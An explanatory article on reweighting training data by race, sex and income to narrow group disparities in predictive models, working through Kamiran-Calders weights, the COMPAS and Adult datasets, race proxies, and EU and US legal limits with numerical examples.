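# Reweighting training data by race, income and other sensitive attributes to reduce group disparities in predictive models

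## What a training weight does, and how group disparities are measured

Reweighting means training a predictive model so that some examples count more than others. In research on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated predictions treat different groups of people, the weights depend on a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or income that researchers use to group people when they measure disparities. Developers reweight to narrow a gap between groups, for instance when a model misses more illness in one group than in another. The weights can be fixed, meaning they are set from the data before training starts, or adaptive, meaning they change during training in response to how the current model treats each group.

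The best-known case of such a gap comes from Broward County, Florida, where officials deciding whether to release defendants before trial use a commercial score called COMPAS, which rates a person's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the analysis behind the US news organisation's 2016 investigation, compared the scores with two years of arrest records. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

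### The weighted loss and weighted sampling

Most predictive models learn by minimising an average. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how far the model's prediction lies from the recorded label, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. With n examples, training looks for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Every example counts equally here, so a group's influence is proportional to its size. If one group supplies 90% of the examples, its average loss makes up 90% of the objective, and a change that helps it slightly can outweigh a change that hurts the other group a good deal. The weighted loss multiplies each example's loss by a weight wᵢ:

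L′(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Giving a training example a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice, and giving it a weight of 0 has the same effect as removing it. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) set each weight to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. If one group makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the data, its examples get a weight of 6. Examples from the other group, which makes up 40% of the population and 90% of the data, get a weight of 0.44.

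Changing how often each example comes up achieves the same thing. Models usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly draws an example (or a small batch), computes the gradient of its loss, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves θ a small step the other way. Suppose each draw picks example i with probability pᵢ. The average gradient over many draws is

E[∇ℓᵢ(θ)] = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ) = ∇ Σᵢ pᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

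The right-hand side is the gradient of a loss in which example i has weight pᵢ. Setting wᵢ = n pᵢ makes it identical to the gradient of L′. Weighted sampling and a weighted loss therefore produce the same gradient on average. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to build a training method that changes only how the program draws its batches.

Weighting a group's examples and sampling them more often are equivalent only on average, and single steps can differ a lot. An and colleagues show this with a one-parameter problem that has two resting points, a better one at θ = 1 and a worse one at θ = −1. Near the better point, only examples from the second group, which has a weight of 6, have any gradient. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, each draw from that group moves θ by three times its distance from 1, so θ lands twice as far away on the other side. After a few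 such draws, θ leaves the area around 1 and settles at −1. With weighted sampling, the same group is drawn six times as often at normal weight, so each draw halves the distance and θ stays near 1.

### Four measures on one table

Ŷ is the model's prediction and Y is the recorded label, each either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in P(Ŷ = 1), the rate of positive predictions. It doesn't depend on the labels. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the true positive rate, and is the same size as the difference in false negative rates. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the equal opportunity gap and the difference in false positive rates, so it also covers people whose label is negative. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where that accuracy is lowest.

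ProPublica's counts are enough to compute all four. A positive prediction here means a medium or high score, and a positive label means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 | |
| Re-arrested, low score | 532 | 461 | |
| Not re-arrested, higher score | 805 | 349 | |
| Not re-arrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 | |
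| Positive predictions | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 points |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 points |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 3.2 points |

(Differences come from the unrounded rates.)

The demographic parity gap is 24.0 points, the equal opportunity gap is 19.7 and the equalized odds gap is 21.4. Worst-group accuracy is 63.8%. Accuracy alone would barely have revealed a problem, because the score flags too many Black defendants and too few white ones, which leaves the two groups with similar overall error rates. The meaning of a gap also depends on what a positive prediction stands for. In lending or hiring it is the outcome the applicant wants, but here it can keep someone in jail.

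### Where disparities come from, and what a weight can do about them

One source of group disparities is a shortage of examples. When a group is small, fitting it well does little to lower the average loss. Giving the group's examples more weight raises its share of the objective, but it doesn't add the variety that data from more people would.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a more specific form of scarcity, in which the data lack positive cases from one group. For example, nine applicants from that group might all look promising, though only six are truly positive. If only two of those six make it into the data, negatives outnumber positives three to two, and a learner that minimises errors will reject all such applicants. Giving each remaining positive a weight of 3 restores the original balance, and the learner returns to the right rule, which is to accept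 them. Scarcity does not explain every gap, however. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found in US census data that larger datasets did not necessarily reduce disparities.

Label bias is a separate problem in which the recorded labels are systematically wrong for a group. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of a hospital survey in which one interviewer records anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region look more anxious than they are. Weights can sometimes offset this bias. Blum and Stangl assume that two groups have the same base rate (the share whose true label is positive) and that the labelling process turns a fixed fraction of one group's positives into negatives. They prove that, under those conditions, it is enough to raise the weight of that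 group's remaining positives until its weighted share of positives matches the other group's. Kamiran-Calders weights also equalize these shares, by making group and label statistically independent in the weighted data.

The repair fails when missing examples and wrong labels occur together. Blum and Stangl's counterexample can be illustrated with 800 people, of whom 200 are truly positive. Two-thirds of the 600 negatives never enter the data, leaving 200 negatives, and half of the 200 positives are wrongly labeled negative. The recorded share of positives is then 100 out of 400, or 25%, which equals the true rate, so a method that compares shares makes no correction. But because of the wrong labels, the true rule makes as many errors on this data as rejecting everyone does.

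Finally, base rates can truly differ between groups. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives breast cancer, which is more common in women than in men, as a case where demographic parity is the wrong goal. Reweighting will still change the predictions, but the data has no distortion to correct, and the change can increase the number of missed cases in the group with more illness.

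Label bias and a true difference between groups can look identical in the data. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. Records in the United States show less of it among women from racial and ethnic minorities, who are also less likely to be screened. Weights that even out the rates distort the predictions if the records are accurate, but may partly correct the records if clinicians are missing cases. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) states that for any training dataset one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well, so choosing between them requires outside evidence.

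In the COMPAS data in the table above, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that re-arrest is a poor measure of reoffending, because policing differs from place to place and the resulting error is correlated with race.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A simpler remedy would be to remove race or sex from the data so that the model cannot use it. Kamiran and Calders tested this by training decision trees on four datasets with and without the sensitive attribute and measuring the demographic parity gap in the predictions.

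| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% | down 16.99 points |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% | down 2.07 points |
| German Credit | 11.09% | 9.32% | down 1.77 points |
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% | up 0.17 points |

Deleting the sensitive column barely changed the gap on Census Income, and if anything widened it. On the Dutch census, the gap fell by about half, to almost 18 points. Gaps remain because other columns carry the same information, which Kamiran and Calders call the redlining effect. Census Income, for example, has a column for family relationship whose values include "husband" and "wife". Also deleting the most closely correlated columns reduced the disparity further, but it usually reduced accuracy too.

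Image data may have no separate column for a sensitive attribute that could be deleted. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recognise patients' groups from medical scans and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers recognised race (white or non-white) from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.94 to 0.95, and sex with 0.98 or more. They recognised sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of only 0.64.

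This affects how much harm label bias does. In a second experiment, a random 25% of one group's positive cases were relabelled as negative, and disease classifiers trained on this data were tested on clean labels. When the group was hard to recognise (an AUC below 0.9), accuracy showed no statistically significant drop, because the other group's correct labels mostly made up for the errors. As groups became easier to recognise, accuracy fell more, mainly for the mislabelled group. A model that can infer the group can learn a separate, wrong rule for it, even when the attribute is not an input.

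In Kamiran and Calders's reweighting method, the developer uses the sensitive attribute to set the weights during training and leaves it out at prediction time.

### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

Much of the evidence on reweighting comes from two datasets. One is Adult, also called Census Income. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data. It contains 14 attributes for each of 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The percentage of men who earn more than that is 19.45 points higher than the percentage of women.

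The Adult dataset's main weakness is its income threshold of 50,000 dollars. Ding and colleagues traced the original records and found that this was the 76th percentile of income in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard logistic regression reached 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, which implies roughly 81% for men. A method that favours the sex with the lower accuracy would therefore favour men on this dataset. The threshold also makes fairness methods look less harmful to accuracy. When Ding and colleagues lowered it to around 25,000 dollars, close to the median, closing the demographic parity gap reduced accuracy significantly more. They published replacement datasets from newer census surveys, including an income task with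 1.66 million people.

ProPublica assembled the COMPAS dataset, whose two-year version has 7,214 defendants. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in it. ProPublica dropped people it had observed for less than two years if they had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. That left 998 extra recidivists and inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error doesn't affect false positive rates, which involve only people without a new arrest, and it hardly changes false negative rates. It does change the base rates that fixed weights depend on.

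Other flaws are harder to fix. Bao and colleagues note that officers' records of race are often inconsistent and that re-arrest is observable only for people who were not in detention. The most serious problem is the label, because every error rate in the COMPAS table is calculated with re-arrest as the ground truth. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) similarly argues that when medical images are labeled by different standards for different groups, evaluation results are hard to interpret because there is no reliable ground truth.

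Researchers still use both datasets. *FairSplit* (2026) tests its new method for fair classification on Adult and COMPAS, alongside three sets of face images. A good result on these two may not carry over to other data. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, drawn from 44 datasets. The ranking of the methods varied considerably across combinations, and no method consistently performed best.

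## Before weighting: choosing the fairness target, the groups and the source of the attribute

Before computing weights, a developer has to decide which disparity to reduce and between which groups, and then find a lawful way to learn each person's group. A mistake at this stage can make correctly computed weights harm the people the developer wants to help.

### Matching the target to the cause of the gap

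Equal positive rates are a sensible target when the labels record unfair decisions. Ionescu and colleagues note that Black mortgage applicants have been less likely to get a loan than equally qualified white applicants. If a model approves more Black applicants, its predictions will differ from the historical labels, but in this case that is an improvement. Equal error rates would be a poor target on such data because error rates are calculated as if the labels were correct.

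Equal error rates are a suitable target when the labels are reliable and base rates truly differ between groups. In health care, the error that matters is usually the false negative, a sick person whom the model misses, while in criminal justice it may be the false positive. Kamiran-Calders weights push a model towards equal positive rates, even if the developer adopted them to equalize false negative rates. Ionescu and colleagues suggest equalizing false negative rates by giving each group its own decision threshold, though they did not test this.

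Raising worst-group accuracy is a suitable target when the labels are sound but the model has too few examples to learn a small group well. Worst-group accuracy rises only if the model improves for the group with the lowest accuracy, whereas a gap between groups can close because the model gets worse for the better-off group. However, when base rates differ a lot, this target can favour the wrong group, as it would favour men in the Adult data.

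### Postpartum depression, with accurate labels and with missed cases

Suppose a dataset covers 10,000 women, 2,000 of them from a minority group, and that 13.5% of the minority group and 10% of the others have postpartum depression, the rates Ionescu and colleagues use in one of their simulations. If the labels are accurate, the data contain 270 minority cases and 800 other cases, an overall rate of 10.7%. At that rate, 2,000 women would have 214 cases, so Kamiran-Calders weights count each minority case as 214/270, or 0.79, of a case. The model then learns to predict less depression in the minority group, even though depression is more common there. When the labels are accurate, as here, the developer should compare rates of missed cases rather than rates of positive predictions.

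Now suppose clinicians miss many cases, and miss more of them in the minority group. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, measured this by linking survey answers to insurance claims for women in Michigan who had recently given birth and had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Among those who reported symptoms of depression, 44.5% of white women but only 27.2% of Black women had a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder.

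At those rates, the 10,000 women include 73 recorded cases in the minority group and 356 among the others. The recorded rates are 3.7% and 4.5%, so the minority group now appears to have less depression, and the weight on each of its recorded cases rises to about 1.2. This moves the model in the right direction but not far enough, because the weights give both groups a rate of 4.3%, while the minority group's true rate is higher than the other group's. The weights also don't correct for the 641 cases missing from the data.

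Both situations occur in studies of real patients. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models of Postpartum Depression* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used Medicaid records, with diagnoses as labels. White women had about twice the odds of a diagnosis after adjustment for risk. A logistic regression predicted depression for Black women at 31% of the rate for white women. Reweighting raised this to 79%, and leaving race out of the model raised it to 61%. If the diagnoses undercount Black women's cases, as in Michigan, the change is a partial correction.

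In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) predicted the result of their Los Angeles hospital's routine depression screening after a birth, instead of a diagnosis. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely than non-Hispanic white patients to screen positive, with odds ratios of 1.47 on one questionnaire and 1.38 on another. Without weights, the models predicted a positive screen 23.8 percentage points more often for minority patients and had a false negative rate 18.4 points lower for them. Kamiran-Calders weights, which gave more influence to white patients' positive screens, reduced the gap in positive predictions to 2.2 points and left minority patients with a false negative rate 1.8 points higher. Both gaps shrank, but Wong and colleagues warn that the weights may have brought back a bias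 against minority patients.

Other evidence suggests that the higher rate of positive screens reflects a real difference. The review *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) cites a study of 655 women in which Black women had 2.16 times the adjusted odds of early depressive symptoms. But screening can also miss cases. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms on questionnaires than their diagnoses suggested.

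Researchers disagree about where the missing diagnoses come from. Hall and colleagues cite a Midwestern health system that was about 20% less likely to screen Black patients. But in *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis* (2026), a study of 79,992 deliveries in a Midwestern system, Black, Hispanic and Asian women were more likely than white women to be screened but less likely to be diagnosed. A survey in seven US jurisdictions found no racial difference in self-reported diagnoses, though Hall and colleagues suspect that some respondents reported their own view of their health rather than a clinician's. Developers therefore need local evidence of how a label was produced, and may gain more from a better label than from any weights.

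### Income bands and small cells

Income is continuous, so developers have to divide it into groups. Cuts at fifths of the distribution give bands of equal size. Cuts at a policy limit, such as the income ceiling for a public benefit, reflect a distinction that affects people's lives but can produce very uneven bands. Either way, people with nearly identical incomes on opposite sides of a cut can get different weights, and comparing bands hides disparities within them. Because moving the cuts can change the measured gap, developers should choose them before looking at the model's results, and then check whether other reasonable cuts lead to the same conclusion.

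Crossing income with race quickly produces very small cells. The table below is for 10,000 people with the same racial mix as the hospital in Wong and colleagues' study. It assumes that 10% of each racial group has a positive label and that each group is spread evenly over five income bands. Seven racial categories, five bands and two labels make 70 cells. The last column assumes that the developer sets aside 30% of the data for testing.

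| Group | People | Positive cases | Positive cases per income band | Of these, in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 5,632 | 563 | 113 | 34 |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 1,220 | 122 | 24 | 7 |
| Other | 1,104 | 110 | 22 | 7 |
| Hispanic white | 948 | 95 | 19 | 6 |
| Black | 722 | 72 | 14 | 4 |
| Multiple races | 312 | 31 | 6 | 2 |
| Not given | 62 | 6 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

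With four positive cases in a test cell, one more missed case moves the false negative rate by 25 percentage points. In the smallest group, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the five bands has no positive cases. No weight can make up for an empty cell, and a nearly empty one can get an extreme weight. If a cell holds one case where independence between group and label would predict six, that person's record counts six times. Real incomes differ between racial groups, so some cells will be smaller than those in the table.

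Researchers usually merge small groups. Wong and colleagues separated Hispanic from non-Hispanic patients only among white patients, because the other combinations were too small to analyse. Hall and colleagues compared only Black and white women for the same reason. Merging may hide a disparity that affects only part of a merged group.

Weighting by race and by income separately also avoids small cells, but it can miss a disparity that exists only in combination. Suppose there are four equally sized groups, and the positive share is 5% for low-income Black and high-income white people and 15% for high-income Black and low-income white people. Every race and every income level then has a positive share of 10%, so neither set of weights changes anything. Ionescu and colleagues did not test combined groups, but they expect that small groups and extreme weights could increase the harms of reweighting.

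### Self-report, records and proxies

Asking people is the most direct way to learn their group. At Wong and colleagues' hospital, patients stated their race at intake or through an online portal, and fewer than 1% gave no answer. The researchers kept the patients who didn't answer as a separate category, since they may differ systematically from those who did. Administrative records make asking unnecessary, but someone else may have filled in the entry. The race entries in the COMPAS data, for example, come from inconsistent police records.

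When neither source is available, analysts estimate race from other information. A common method in US lending, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address with census data:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(place | race) × P(race)

The formula assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. A US consumer finance regulator used this method in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics objected that the method overstated disparities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why it did.

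In their simplest example, a high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group counts all approved applicants as A and all rejected applicants as B, and so measures a gap of 100 points.

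Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead, for instance as 70% A and 30% B. This gives the correct 40 points here, because the lender treats neighbours alike. In general, the error of the fractional estimate for a group g is

−E[Cov(1(group = g), Y | Z)] / P(group = g)

where Y is the decision and Z is the information behind the proxy. The error is zero if the decision does not depend on group among people with the same Z. If neighbours from different groups have different approval rates, the estimate can be too high or too low.

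Chen and colleagues then tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' stated race. When they used the racial mix of each census tract as the proxy, assigning each person to a single group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while fractional counting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a race made the overstatement worse. It also increased the share of applicants with no assigned race, from 6.5% at a required probability of 50% to 63% at 90%.

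The same errors carry over into training weights. A second example from Chen and colleagues uses the same neighbourhoods, but the lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the low-income one. Overall, 55% of A and 45% of B get a loan, a gap of 10 points. Assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group changes the estimated approval rates to 73% for A and 27% for B, a gap of 46 points.

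With the true groups, each approved applicant from B would get a Kamiran-Calders weight of 50/45, or 1.11. With the assigned groups, approved applicants get a weight of 1.85 in the low-income neighbourhood and 0.68 in the high-income one. Of the 45 approved applicants from B, the 24 in the high-income neighbourhood are therefore weighted down when they should be weighted up. The other 21 are weighted up so much that the true gap reverses. The weighted approval rate is about 45% for A and 55% for B, but a developer who sees only the assigned groups would measure no gap.

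Averaging the two groups' weights in proportion to each neighbourhood's mix of the groups is safer in this example, because it narrows the true gap from 10 points to about 7 without reversing it. Some adaptive methods train without group labels, but a developer still needs the attribute to check the result.

### What the law allows

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, added the main EU rule, Article 4a of the AI Act. The article covers special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Sex and income are not special categories, so the ordinary rules on personal data apply to them.

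*Article 4a*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to exceptionally process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot serve this purpose effectively. They must also pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access to it, keep it from other parties, and record why they needed it. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

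The deletion rule is awkward for reweighting because a developer who has deleted the race data cannot compute new weights when the training data change. Deleting the race column also may not be enough. Each combination of group and label normally has its own weight, so anyone who can see a person's label and weight may be able to work out that person's race.

Article 4a extends the same permission, under the same conditions, to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, in which bias can keep some groups from getting services. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that many of the obligations for high-risk systems now start only in 2027 or 2028.

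The European Commission proposed a looser test, requiring only that the processing be "necessary". According to the National Law Review, two EU data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the law keep requiring strict necessity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the legislators restored the stricter wording. The text is still ambiguous. On a strict reading, a developer must first try synthetic data or weights based on less sensitive attributes. On a looser reading, the word "effectively" allows the developer to use real race data wherever these substitutes are as inaccurate as the neighbourhood proxy above.

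US law treats credit and employment separately. Under the credit rules as Chen and colleagues described them in 2019, card and car loan companies had to show that they did not discriminate by race, but could not require applicants to state their race. They could ask applicants to volunteer it, on the understanding that it would be used only to check compliance. Regulators could use estimated race to look for disparities, but nobody could use it to make lending decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects sex, age, marital status and receipt of public assistance, but not income in general. Regulators can revise the detailed rules without a new statute, so a lender should check the current text.

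It is debatable whether weighting training data by race counts as using race in a decision. One view is that it does, because the weights change the model and therefore some applicants' results. The opposing view is that it doesn't, because a model without race as an input gives the same answer to two applicants with identical files, whatever their race.

Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate decision thresholds for each group would conflict directly with this rule if the model's score counts as such a test. An employer has a better argument for training weights, because they are applied before the model scores anyone, but a challenger could still argue that they "otherwise alter the results".

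## Computing fixed weights before training

Kamiran-Calders weights are the usual choice of fixed weights. All examples in a cell, meaning those that share the same group and the same label, get the same weight. For group g and label y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(group = g) × P(label = y) / P(group = g and label = y)

The numerator is the share of the data that the cell would have if group and label were statistically independent. The denominator is its actual share. A cell with fewer examples than expected under independence gets a weight above 1, and a cell with more gets a weight below 1.

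If a dataset has n examples, with n_g in the group, n_y with the label and n_gy in the cell that combines them, each example in that cell gets a weight of n_g n_y / (n n_gy). The cell's total weight is then n_g n_y / n, so the weighted share of positives in every group equals the share in the whole dataset. Each group and each label keeps its original total weight. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep the overall share of positives unchanged because favourable decisions are often scarce, as when a bank can make only a limited number of loans.

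### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants. The employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. The score in the table is a simple model's estimate of each applicant's chance of being hired. One of the sampling methods below uses this score.

| No. | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest qualification | Job type | Result | Score | Weight |
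|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Native | High school | Board | Hired | 98% | 0.75 |
| 2 | Man | Native | University | Board | Hired | 89% | 0.75 |
| 3 | Man | Native | High school | Board | Hired | 98% | 0.75 |
| 4 | Man | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Hired | 69% | 0.75 |
| 5 | Man | Non-native | University | Healthcare | Rejected | 30% | 2 |
| 6 | Woman | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected | 2% | 0.67 |
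| 7 | Woman | Native | High school | Education | Rejected | 40% | 0.67 |
| 8 | Woman | Native | None | Healthcare | Hired | 76% | 1.5 |
| 9 | Woman | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected | 2% | 0.67 |
| 10 | Woman | Native | High school | Board | Hired | 93% | 1.5 |

Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got a job, so if sex and hiring were independent, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They actually make up 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the weights for the other three combinations of sex and hiring outcome.

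| Cell | Applicants | Share if independent | Observed share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Hired men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 3/(3 + 2) = 60% for women and 60% for men.

The largest weight falls on applicant 5, the only rejected man. He carries a fifth of the total weight, so anything peculiar to his record counts double. He is also non-native, so the weights that close the hiring gap between the sexes widen the gap between the ethnic groups from 58 points to 70. The employer hired 83% of native and 25% of non-native applicants, but in the weighted data those rates are 89% and 18%.

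Equal rates in the training data don't guarantee equal rates in the predictions. In the weighted data, the most accurate rule based on job type alone still accepts everyone who applied for a board or healthcare job and rejects everyone who applied for an education job. All three education applicants are women, so this rule accepts all five men and only two of the five women. The weights have a more predictable effect when the group is an input to the model. In a logistic regression, they then shift each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, as Ionescu and colleagues explain.

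### Why equal group sizes are not enough

Another common method gives every group the same total weight. This changes nothing for the ten applicants, because five are men and five are women. The 40-point gap comes from how the labels are distributed within each group.

The two methods also differ when group sizes are unequal. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, adapt an example from a fire department's promotion exam, in which five of seven white candidates but only one of three Hispanic candidates were promoted. Equalising group sizes would give each white candidate a weight of 0.71 and each Hispanic candidate 1.67, leaving the promotion rates at 71% and 33%. Kamiran-Calders weights are 0.84 for promoted and 1.4 for rejected white candidates, and 1.8 for promoted and 0.6 for rejected Hispanic candidates. They bring both rates to 60%, but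 the Hispanic candidates still have only 30% of the total weight. Kamiran-Calders weights are therefore a poor remedy when a group is too small for the model to learn it well.

### Uniform and preferential sampling

For learning algorithms that cannot accept weights, Kamiran and Calders instead resize each cell of the training data so that its number of examples matches its total weight. Among the ten applicants, hired women increase from two to three and rejected men from one to two, while rejected women decrease from three to two and hired men from four to three.

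Uniform sampling draws the required number of examples at random from each cell, with replacement. This matches the weights on average, but with so few examples, a sample can easily leave someone out. There is a 25% chance that all three draws from the two hired women pick the same woman, which drops the other from the training data.

Preferential sampling trains a model on the original data to score everyone, then duplicates or drops examples in each cell, starting with those closest to the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Kamiran and Calders reason that discrimination is most likely to have affected borderline cases. In this example, the method duplicates applicant 8, the hired woman with the lower score, and applicant 5, the rejected man. It drops applicant 7, the rejected woman with the highest score, and applicant 4, the hired man with the lowest score.

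In the new data, three of five men and three of five women were hired. But the new data leaves out applicant 4, the only non-native person the employer hired, and applicant 7, the only native person it rejected. As a result, every native applicant in the new data was hired and every non-native applicant was rejected. The example is extreme because it has only ten people, but a developer who resamples by one attribute should check what happens to the other attributes.

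### The 2012 experiments

In experiments published in 2012, Kamiran and Calders tested weighting, both kinds of sampling, and a method they call massaging, which changes labels instead of weights. Massaging relabels the most promising rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted, and the same number of the least promising accepted members of the other group as rejected. Among the ten applicants, swapping the labels of applicants 7 and 4 would be enough to equalise the two groups' hiring rates.

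The researchers used 10-fold cross-validation, splitting each dataset into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They altered only the training parts, so the reported accuracy and disparity were measured on original data. They combined the methods with several standard classifiers, including a decision tree, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, all with default settings.

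On Census Income, preferential sampling cut the decision tree's demographic parity gap from 16.48% to 3.32%, while its accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Unlike in the standard method, the tree could use a person's sex at prediction time. Results were similar overall when sex was not available. In that setting, preferential sampling cut the gap of a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier from 17.93% to 0.11%.

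The loss of 1.75 points of accuracy is small by one standard. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a developer narrows the gap by changing a classifier's predictions at random within each group, the expected loss of accuracy is at least

(2a − 1) × (smaller group's share of the data) × (reduction in the gap)

where a is the original accuracy. With an accuracy of 86.05%, a third of the data from women and a reduction of 13.16 points, this comes to about 3.1 points. Preferential sampling did better, presumably because most of the predictions that changed were uncertain ones. By another standard the loss is larger. Predicting a low income for everyone would already be right about 76% of the time and would have no gap at all, so the 1.75 points are more than a sixth of what the tree had added.

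On Census Income, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and low disparity, ahead of uniform sampling and reweighing, which is Kamiran and Calders' term for using weights. Reweighing did keep accuracy high. One likely reason it fell behind is that weights change the influence of a whole cell, including people whose result was clear, while massaging and preferential sampling concentrate on borderline cases. All the methods worked better with classifiers that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees.

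A newer comparison by Saini and colleagues is less encouraging. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 11 datasets with Kamiran-Calders weights and with equal weights. For each of 20 splits of the data, they trained 1,000 forests with different random seeds and scored the best available combinations of predictive performance and fairness on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights raised the score by 0.045 (95% interval −0.043 to 0.136) when fairness meant demographic parity, and lowered it by 0.007 when fairness meant similar false negative rates, with an interval that also included zero. These results give little reason to expect a better trade-off from the weights on a typical dataset, although the intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit. Because the score combines both goals, it also would not rise if the weights narrowed a gap but reduced performance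 by a matching amount.

### Inspecting the weights

Large weights make a model depend on fewer people. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would carry as much information as the weighted set:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces the formula to work by Kish in 1965. For the ten applicants, the weights add up to 10 and their squares to 12.08, so the effective sample size is 10²/12.08, or about 8.3. In a large dataset with moderate disparities, the loss is smaller. On Census Income, where about 30% of men and 11% of women have the higher income, high-income women get the largest weight, about 2.2, and the effective sample size is about 93% of the actual one.

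*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weights, explains that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. Kamiran-Calders weights depend directly on the label, so the formula gives only a rough guide for them. The paper also recommends scaling the weights to average 1 and then checking their distribution, for example the quartiles and the shares above 2 and below 0.5. Kamiran-Calders weights already average 1 if no cell is empty.

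A low effective sample size can be worth accepting. In a simulated survey of 1,000 people in *balance*, the weights ranged from 0.31 to 11.65 and reduced the effective sample size to 527. Weighting widened the confidence interval for average happiness by about a third but cut the error in the average from 7.7 points to 2.9.

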